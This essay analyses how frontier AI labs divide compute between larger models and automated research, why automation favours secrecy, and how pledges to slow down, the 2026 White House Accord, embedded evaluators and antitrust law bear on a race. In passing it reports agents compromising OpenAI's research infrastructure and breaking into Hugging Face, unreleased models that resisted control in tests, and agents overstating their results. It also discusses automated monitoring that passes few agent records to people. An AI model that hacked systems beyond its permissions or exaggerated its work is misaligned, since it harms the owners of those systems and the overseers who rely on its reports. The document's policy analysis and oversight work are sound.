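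Over a year or more, larger models and research can help each other, because a stronger model does better research, which makes the next model stronger. Anthropic has described a scenario in which AI improves itself without human help and, as The Decoder reports, only compute limits the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, sees "closing the loop" in this way as the company's core business plan.

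Training a larger model takes chips away from research, so it speeds up research overall only if the model helps enough, for long enough. By Greenblatt's formula, a lab that moves 60% of its research compute into a training run for three months will make 66% of its usual progress during that time. To make up the loss, the new model must make research labour 1.7 times as productive if the lab uses it for the next three months and then replaces it, or 1.2 times if the lab uses it for nine months. These thresholds ignore the chips needed to run the model as a research assistant and the money the lab earns from customers who use it.

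Cotra's estimate for Anthropic, a four- to ninefold increase in research labour, is far above both thresholds. But it covers the combined effect of all the AI tools the company had adopted, not the benefit of moving from one model to the next. Nobody has published a measurement of that benefit, so it is plausible but unproven that larger models speed up research enough to make up for the computing power they use.

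As labs get more chips, dividing them between larger models and research becomes easier, but they still have to choose. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A lab with that kind of increase can expand its training runs and its experiments at the same time. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra was the company's first model trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to 卜, in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”*. Even if these were all Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each with the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, 100,000 of them would provide only about 15% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

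### How competition affects the choice

Competition should make a lab prefer whatever improves its next release. A lab that develops the method for raising efficiency by a factor of 1.5 has 90 effective units for its next model, while a rival that skipped the experiments has 100. The lab has the worse product for one generation and expects to be well ahead in the following one. If the rival learns the method before then, from a paper or a new employee, both labs will have 150 units, though only one spent computing power on the research. Full publication would make this problem worse, at least for research that takes a long time to produce benefits.

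The clearest evidence for such a preference is OpenAI's decision not to do a larger training run for GPT-5, which Epoch AI attributes to market pressure. However, Epoch AI inferred this motive from outside the company, and OpenAI also had technical trouble with larger runs.

The quickest route in that case was more reinforcement learning rather than a larger model. In 2026 the same pressure may favour automated research. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to close the loop.

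There is less evidence that competition leaves research as a whole short of computing power. About nine-tenths of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 went to work other than final training runs, and Anthropic devoted most of its compute to R&D in early 2026 while customers were asking for more. Anthropic also seems willing to give up some immediate revenue for model development. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* reports that its finance chief, Krishna Rao, has said the company keeps a minimum amount of compute for that work even when this makes customers harder to serve.

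Competition has therefore probably influenced which research the labs do more than how much they do. Even the evidence for that comes mainly from one decision at one company. OpenAI could test it, since it already tracks how many GPUs each class of model receives from week to week. Those records would show whether GPUs regularly moved from long-term experiments to the next release after a rival launched a model.

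## Automated research and the value of secrecy

Moving chips to automated research is useful to a lab only if AI systems can do good research with them. OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements of this in the autumn of 2026, and other researchers ran tests comparing AI systems with people. The results suggest that AI systems are good at carrying out research ideas but much weaker at coming up with the best ones. That gives a lab more reason to keep its best ideas secret, because a rival's agents can quickly put them to use.

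### What the labs report

OpenAI tracks the work its researchers give to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code over many steps. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. It updated the method in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. The rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

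The agents' success also depended on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If researchers learn which tasks agents do badly and stop assigning them, the success rate will rise even if the agents are no better. However, the September report found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower the rate. The agents probably improved, but the figures cannot show by how much.

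Researchers are using agents more. The median researcher used about $2,400 worth a day in October at list prices, roughly four times as much as in mid-August. By then, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 standard workdays for every day of human work. These figures measure activity, so they include agents' work on pointless experiments.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. Under Greenblatt's formula for research progress, losing that much compute would slow a team to 85% of its normal pace, and losing that much staff would slow it to 76%. The researchers therefore valued agents as if they made research about 17% to 32% faster. Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence, but these imply a much smaller effect than METR attributed to AI at Anthropic.

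Anthropic measured how much of its research and development was led by AI. According to IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how each kind of work was done, and a separate Claude evaluator rated AI's part in it on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely on its own). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level request and people only supervise.

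By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. The measure's main weakness is that Claude rated its own contribution. The 26% cannot be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because OpenAI counts successes among tasks that people chose to give to agents, while Anthropic tries to cover all its research and development.

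### Comparisons with human researchers

The best result for AI came from a direct comparison with experts. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. Each of its eight tasks posed a fixed research problem. The model designed the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. It could use up to 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts attempted the same tasks, with at least two on each, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard.

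Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best experts, but the 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so it may have been only slightly more efficient. At the 2.3 estimate, if an expert needed all 40 hours to reach a certain score, the model would need about 17. On average, its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. Sherburn keeps the tasks private so that future models cannot train on them, but this also makes the result harder for others to check.

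*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test from Epoch AI, in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' write-ups overstated their findings.

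The test covers only one human method, which had already worked well enough to publish, and many human researchers would also fail to match it. The failure is still informative because a lab that wants to automate research needs successes of this kind.

AI models also still struggle with more ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a trial of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, in which none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

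### Why these results can all be true

In most of OpenAI's tasks, a person has already decided what is worth doing. OpenAI reports that high-level planning accounts for very little of what its agents write, and that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. TasteVal also gives the model a problem and a way to score progress. The agents in Epoch AI's test, however, had to find the central idea themselves.

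Full automation is even harder for longer projects. Suppose a project needs five tasks in a row, and an agent has a 46% chance of completing each one without help. If the chances are independent, the agent finishes the whole project only 2% of the time (0.46^5). If a researcher corrected it after each failure, the same agent could save much of the work on nearly every project. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

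Models' research speed may also be improving faster than the quality of their results. In TasteVal, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but their final scores have kept doubling every 14.6 months. An agent can therefore reach an expert's result sooner without going much further than the expert did.

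Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task public models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every 3.6 months. The strongest models inside the labs may already be better at finding ideas than the ones outsiders have tested.

These measurements don't show how much faster a whole lab is moving. Anthropic estimated that AI's help to its staff would have to grow about tenfold to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that people working about five times as fast would be enough.

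### How a private method widens a lead

A lab with many agents can adopt a new method throughout the company almost at once by giving every agent the same new instructions, whereas human teams need time to hear about the method, learn it and change how they work. If the method also speeds up research, the lab's lead keeps growing for as long as the method stays secret.

Suppose a secret method makes a lab's research *a* times as fast and rivals carry on at the old pace. After *t* months, the lab has gained

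(a − 1) × t

months of progress on them. The table uses speeds of 1.3, 2 and 3, the range METR considered plausible for Anthropic's acceleration, though real rivals would probably be speeding up too.

| Speed compared with rivals | Lead gained in 3 months | In 6 months | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.9 months | 1.8 months | 3.6 months |
| 2 times | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
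| 3 times | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |

Outsiders would see little of this lead until the lab released a model or published its figures. Nobody has shown that any lab has gained a lead in this way, and a shortage of chips would limit how large it could become. The gap between closed and open-weight models has stayed at a few months, but that comparison covers only released models. METR's assessment gives some indication of how much Anthropic values such secrets, since the company redacted evidence that might have helped other developers go faster.

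### When a hint is enough

Automation also makes it easier for rivals to use what a lab reveals. Mathematicians already face this problem. In September 2026 Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), warned that people were using up good open problems faster than they could replace them. He said that even a rumour that someone was working on a problem could set off a huge AI-powered effort to "flatten" it before the original project could reach its full potential. Researchers might then stop sharing promising directions, which Tao thought would seriously damage the field in the long term.

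Tao was talking about open research problems, but AI labs have even more reason to worry, because a lab that loses a race to a result may lose customers, rather than just credit as a mathematician would. A lab can also reveal a research direction without publishing a method, for example by releasing a chart that shows where progress is coming from.

Epoch AI's experiment offers some evidence that a hint helps an agent a lot. Two newer models that already had information about the human training method did better than the two that did not, although they still fell short of the human result. They may have done better partly because they were more capable. But if the information helped, publishing an idea gives rival agents something they would have struggled to find alone.

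Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much a lab benefits when rivals need longer to copy its method. Suppose agents cut the time needed to copy a published method from three months to two weeks. With three otherwise equal labs and Gan's assumption about the value of a month's lead, the publishing lab's chance of winning the market falls from 38% to 34%, just above the 33% it would have with no lead. The copying times are invented, but the example shows that a publishing lab keeps less of its advantage when rivals can copy faster.

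This reason for secrecy could weaken if AI agents become good at finding research ideas. A rival might then discover a lab's method within weeks even if the lab kept it secret, so the lab would lose little by publishing. Existing tests suggest that agents are not yet good enough for this.

### Fewer people who know

Researchers have traditionally taken secrets with them when they left one AI lab for another job. If agents do more of the work, a lab needs to tell fewer people about each project. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks companies of 100 people could in future do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Agents don't take jobs with competitors, and their owner can read everything they write, control whom they contact and delete their memories.

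A smaller research team is less likely to include someone who will report a danger. Suppose each person on a project has a 1% chance in a given year of telling an outsider about a serious problem. The chance that at least one person does so is 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. These figures assume that each person acts independently. In reality colleagues influence one another, but a smaller team still gives regulators and journalists fewer potential sources.

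Staff may also see less of what other teams are doing. OpenAI reports that researchers asked fewer questions in one of its main technical support channels. Attendance fell at sessions where several teams helped colleagues with their experiments, and one team stopped holding them so that it could work on other improvements. This saves time, but when researchers stop bringing their problems to another team, that team has fewer chances to notice that something is wrong.

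AI systems now do most of the checking too. At Anthropic, monitoring software flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week and passed about 50 of them to people, according to IT之家. No company could have staff read every record, so some automatic selection is unavoidable. But if the software misjudges which records matter, people may never see an important one.

For now, both labs employ many people who know what is happening and are willing to talk. More than two dozen sources spoke to Axios for its November report on unreleased models.

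### Keeping the strongest models inside

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes an argument over whether the two companies should stop releasing their most capable models. Sources said both companies had models far more powerful than those on sale, and that the unreleased models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

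As a middle course, a company could keep its models for internal use. This would keep them away from criminals and prevent rivals from training on their answers. The company would know every user and could shut a model down without cutting off customers. Some people favour keeping the models inside the labs but letting outsiders benefit through products for fields such as science and mathematics.

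An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses models itself. The spokesperson said Anthropic might slow down or hold back, and had delayed pretraining one recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

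OpenAI's experience supports Anthropic's argument. In July it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and unreleased models were responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts open models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its controls. An internal model can be especially dangerous because it may work on the code, training runs and monitoring systems for the next model. Withholding a model protects the public mainly from people who would misuse it, and much less from a model that misbehaves on its own.

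Internal use would also deprive outsiders of their best evidence. TasteVal, Epoch AI's tests and METR's measurements of task length all used models available outside the labs. If the labs never released their strongest models, outsiders would depend on figures the companies chose to publish, unless evaluators had access inside the labs. Outsiders would also lose the reports of millions of users, who find failures that a lab's own tests miss.

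A company can still show off what an internal model does well. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. The proof shows a lot about the model's mathematical ability but not how often it disobeys instructions.

Anthropic wrote in September that labs should minimise "the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). OpenAI wants governments to require companies to publicly track AI's progress in improving itself, but also wants to protect proprietary information. Counts of agent-hours and completed tasks satisfy both aims, because they show that research is speeding up without revealing what the agents have discovered. They are much less useful for judging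 whether an internal model is safe.

Neither company is likely to keep its models for internal use permanently, because both need customers to help pay for their chips, and a rival that released a comparable model would take some of those customers. A longer delay before release is more plausible, and it would still give a lab more time to build a lead that nobody outside could see.

### More safety research and cheaper replication

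Automation could also make labs more open and their models safer. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research, including work on alignment and defences against dangerous systems. It acknowledges that safety research may not keep pace with capabilities.

Safety research may be harder to automate, because much of it has no simple score. An agent working on capabilities can run an experiment and see whether the model improved, but one looking for ways to detect deception has to work out what another model believes and intends, which is much harder to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could at least recognise good safety research, by asking them to choose the better research proposal in each of 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences.

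Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may have been little better than chance. The contrast with TasteVal is worrying, even though the two tests used different models, because agents may speed up capability research well before they can choose worthwhile safety research on their own.

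By OpenAI's own count, staff contributions to safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI linked the rise to new hires, staff moving from other work and the response to the Hugging Face break-in, so the rise is evidence of a change in priorities rather than of what automation can do.

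The case that AI will make replication easier is stronger. In CORE-Bench, a test described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later. Universities that can't spare researchers to check every important paper could assign agents instead.

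An agent can replicate an experiment only when the authors have shared their code and data, which frontier labs often withhold. Outsiders also need enough chips, and few have enough to repeat a large training run. They would also have to check the agents' reports, because the agents in Epoch AI's test exaggerated their success. Even a perfect replication shows only that the code produces the same result, not that the experiment supports the authors' conclusion.

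Agents could also remove a common obstacle to publishing safety research: the time it takes to write a paper and tidy up the code. A lab could have agents prepare its unpublished safety results for publication, with a researcher checking each one for errors and for anything that would help attackers. A lab that still kept most of these results private could no longer convincingly blame a lack of time.

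## Promises to slow down and how rivals affect them

Most of the labs' promises to slow down depend in some way on what other labs do, because a lab that slows down alone may lose customers.

### OpenAI's pledge to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing AGI could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

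The pledge could make a race much safer, because a leader has less reason to neglect safety once its closest rival drops out. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety level equals its lead if each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 3.0, 2.8 and 2.0. The leader is 0.2 ahead, so its safety level is 0.2 and it has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. If the second team withdraws, the lead grows to 1.0 and the leader becomes completely safe.

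However, the pledge binds only OpenAI, and only when OpenAI is behind. OpenAI also decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close that rival is to AGI. A company with investors to repay could easily conclude that no rival qualifies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) judged in September that Anthropic was winning the race. OpenAI was still competing with it as hard as ever. That does not prove a breach, because the Charter has no agreed test for being close to AGI. It also has no rule for choosing between two rivals that meet the condition at the same time.

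### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards a model needs once it has dangerous abilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. Both companies have reserved the right to relax those safeguards in response to what others do.

| Policy | When the lab might relax its safeguards | What it promised to do in that case |
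|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent | Consult governments and explain the decision publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | If another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
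| OpenAI, April 2025 | If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid adding meaningfully to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer |

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, had no such clause. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

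Anthropic went further in February 2026 with the third version of its policy. Until then, it had promised to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In the new version, it separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry. It still promised to delay development, but only if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

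The reasoning behind these clauses is that one lab's safeguards achieve little once an equally dangerous model is available without them. This is fairly convincing for misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon will use whichever model provides it.

The same reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because each lab's model can do damage separately. Suppose a careful lab's model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and weaker safeguards would raise that to 5%. If its only rival's model also has a 2% chance, relaxing the safeguards raises the combined risk from 4.0% to 6.9%. If the rival is reckless and its model has a 10% chance, the combined risk rises from 11.8% to 14.5%. The increase is nearly the same in both cases, 2.9 percentage points with a careful rival and 2.7 with a reckless one, so a rival's recklessness hardly excuses relaxing the safeguards.

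These clauses also let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. If one company releases a dangerous model with almost no protection, OpenAI only has to stay somewhat above that level. OpenAI itself judges whether relaxing its safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. The most useful condition is its promise to announce any change, because customers and regulators would have a chance to object.

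### The proposals of 2026

Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* on 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web quotes the essay's warning that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki called for "extreme caution" and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed. In July, Pachocki had signed an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development.

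Pachocki wants commitments like those in the two companies' safety policies to become widely compulsory, with outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them. A government that makes them compulsory should leave out the clauses about rivals. The main justification for those clauses is that a competitor may have no safeguards, and that would no longer apply if the rule bound every competitor.

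About a week later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei wants labs to take enough time to align and protect each model, without halting training, and wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. In Amodei's view, a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to show the failures researchers needed to study. Current models show plenty of these failures, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

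Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, who would check a lab's safety practices and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. This agreement may need government support because of antitrust law. Democratic governments would also seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, but made no such commitment about its speed, which would depend on the agreement between companies.

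If one lab slowed down alone, it would probably achieve much less than a common limit would, and in Gan's model it achieves less than a third as much. But if every lab promises to slow down only when the others do, they can all keep racing without breaking their promises. Somebody has to set a common starting date, or a government has to impose one.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI), and the pacing of frontier development. It could bind companies that had made no promises. Amodei still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

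Amodei also argues that a lab can improve its rivals' behaviour by example. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, Amodei reports, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. This "race to the top" works best for a leading lab, but Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

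In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that Anthropic could set an example from second place. He also suspects that some job candidates name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. Recruiting can plausibly spread habits that take a lab little time, such as publishing risk reports. It is less likely to lead other labs to slow down, because a lab that slows down alone risks losing the position that gives it influence.

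On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested using Pachocki's measure, pretraining loss, which Kaplan considers too easy to manipulate.

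These limits make the length of a slowdown depend on evidence, which is better than fixing it in advance. But they could discourage labs from sharing safety research. Suppose the leader reaches a limit six months before its nearest rival, and each needs four months to develop adequate safeguards. The leader passes the limit in month 4 and the rival in month 10, so the leader keeps its six-month lead. If the leader publishes its safeguards and the rival can adopt them in one month, the rival passes in month 7 and the lead falls to three months. An agreement would need to require labs to share the safeguards that got them past a limit, or the leader would have a commercial reason to keep them secret.

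Someone also has to decide what counts as adequate. Competing labs would be poor judges, since each would gain from holding the others back.

### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (SpaceXAI) and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

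Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
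- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work, receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless.

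The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as morally binding. A company that ignored it would face embarrassment but no penalty. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models or how much compute it may use, so a lab could comply fully without slowing down.

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both descriptions are fair, because the accord gives leading American labs a common structure for finding and reporting problems but does not change their reasons to hurry.

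The board committee could be the most valuable part. According to Basu, the New York Times revealed on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that heard directly from safety staff might have acted on those warnings, but only if its directors were willing to overrule the executives and perhaps delay a release.

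### What the labs have done

OpenAI has interrupted its work in response to specific failures. On 20 July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that ran software containers for training. It later restored the service with restrictions. A two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August mostly moved compute to other models.

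In September, Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". This could make it easier to slow down, because shareholders in a listed company can sell within hours of hearing that a product is delayed. But OpenAI was also raising money privately, and private investors want returns too. On the day of the accord, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

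Anthropic has also held back models. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, months after ChatGPT, and explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability, and it later delayed pretraining another model so that it could strengthen security.

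Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic only sometimes makes short-term sacrifices, and that in some cases it is hard to tell how much choice it had. Anthropic has kept its promise to bring in embedded evaluators, who have begun work. But METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so its delays had not slowed it overall.

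There is less evidence of restraint at the other labs. Karpf notes that Musk, like Altman, responded favourably to Amodei's first essay, and Google, Meta and SpaceXAI all signed the accord. Google's delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro are not evidence of restraint, because the model wasn't ready.

### Who gains from a slower race

Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down, and a company in the lead has an obvious interest in keeping things as they are. It was also preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market worth $30 trillion.

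Some of what Amodei has asked for since would be bad for Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes him arguing that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also argues in the quoted passage that complying with the law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask for the opposite. OpenAI, which Karpf thought was losing, also favours limits. Self-interest may still affect which limits each company prefers, which is a good reason for someone else to write them.

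The effect on smaller rivals depends on the rule. If a rule halved every lab's speed, a follower six months behind would need a year to reach the leader's present position, and the leader would sell its best model for twice as long without serious competition. A rule that stopped labs from passing a fixed level without adequate safeguards would be better for followers, because they could go at full speed until they reached it.

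Audits also cost small companies proportionally more. If an evaluation programme cost $10 million a year, it would equal 0.2% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 but 7% of what MiniMax spent over a similar period. Legislators could reduce the problem by applying the rules only to developers near the frontier, as Amodei's focus on frontier companies implies.

Foreign competition is a harder problem. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were about four months behind the best closed models. If American labs slowed to half speed and Chinese developers kept their pace, the Chinese developers would catch up in eight months, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. This calculation is pessimistic, because American labs have stronger unreleased models, and Chinese developers may progress more slowly when they have fewer new American models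 to learn from.

Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips out of China while seeking an agreement with its government. Mowshowitz agrees that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and supports the three bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass. Export controls could let America slow down for longer without losing that advantage, but probably not indefinitely.

The prospects for an agreement are poor. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down the idea despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping. But the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can help the two governments respond to an accident, but they cannot use it to check how fast each other's labs are moving.

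### Checking that rivals comply

A lab that slows down needs to know how capable each rival's best internal model is, how much compute the rival devotes to capability research, and whether its safeguards have passed the agreed tests. Published models show a rival's capabilities only after a delay, and outsiders can rarely see how it allocates compute or whether its safeguards passed.

Evaluators embedded in every lab could answer these questions without revealing the lab's methods. They would all apply the same tests and publish short answers to the same questions on the same dates. A rival would learn whether a lab's best model was below the limit and whether its research compute had risen, but not how the lab trained the model. This would work only if the labs gave up any right to edit the answers.

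Evaluators would also need to be at the lab all the time. Suppose a lab secretly trains a forbidden model for eight weeks of a 13-week quarter. An evaluator who examines one week at random has a 62% chance of choosing a week when the model was training. A permanent evaluator with access to the lab's computing records could notice the run in its first week, before the lab had gained much of a lead.

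The records must cover all of a lab's compute. An evaluator who watched only Astra in August might have concluded that OpenAI had slowed down. As a second check, evaluators could compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's records with their cloud companies' bills, because both labs lease most of their hardware. Google would be harder to check this way because it runs its own data centres. Chip counts alone would not be enough, because a lab can relabel its capability research.

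Governments could do some of this checking, but only if other labs and the public know what the checks cover. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the US government set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models and kept it confidential. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. The government could release the tests and the standard for passing them while keeping the companies' data secret. Unless it does, labs cannot tell what a rival had to show to complete its review.

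Labs also need to agree in advance on what happens when one of them breaks the limit. If a single breach released every lab from its promise, one lab's cheating could restart the race, and a lab that wanted to speed up would have a reason to accuse a rival. A better agreement would give the offender a short time to stop and have an outside body decide whether it had stopped. If the lab refused, only a government could force it to stop.

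## Antitrust law and cooperation between labs

When a lab says it will slow down if its rivals do, it is making them an offer. If they accept, they have agreed with a competitor to produce less, which is one of the riskiest things a company can do under American antitrust law.

### Why the law distrusts agreements between competitors

Competing companies have to keep their prices down and improve their products, or they lose customers. If they agree to stop competing, customers lose that protection even when the companies mean well. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, therefore bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade".

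Courts apply the ban in two ways, as Felstead explains. Agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output are usually illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without asking whether they did any harm or had a good purpose. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. If two labs built a joint test for dangerous biological knowledge, a court would look at the effects. If they also agreed on a minimum subscription price to pay for the test, a court would probably condemn the price agreement without examining its effects.

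The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce antitrust law, but states, customers and competitors can also sue. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. If an illegal agreement between labs cost 20 million subscribers an extra $1 a month each for a year, the subscribers would have lost $240 million, and the labs could owe them $720 million.

### Which kinds of cooperation are risky

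Felstead identifies four ways in which labs that cooperate on safety could break the law:

- Output restriction: they agree to delay models or limit what the models can do.
- Price fixing: they agree not to undercut each other, so that both can afford safety research.
- Market allocation: one lab takes business customers and the other takes consumers, to avoid duplicating work.
- Exchange of sensitive information: they tell each other their release dates or planned prices, which can help them coordinate without any formal agreement.

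The table applies these categories to the main kinds of cooperation between labs.

| Cooperation | Legal risk | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Low | Including prices, release dates or customer data |
| Testing each other's models | Low for released models, less certain for unreleased ones | Learning what a rival will sell next |
| Setting safety standards | Usually low to moderate | Using the standard to shut out a competitor |
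| Exchanging development plans | High | Discussing future models in private |
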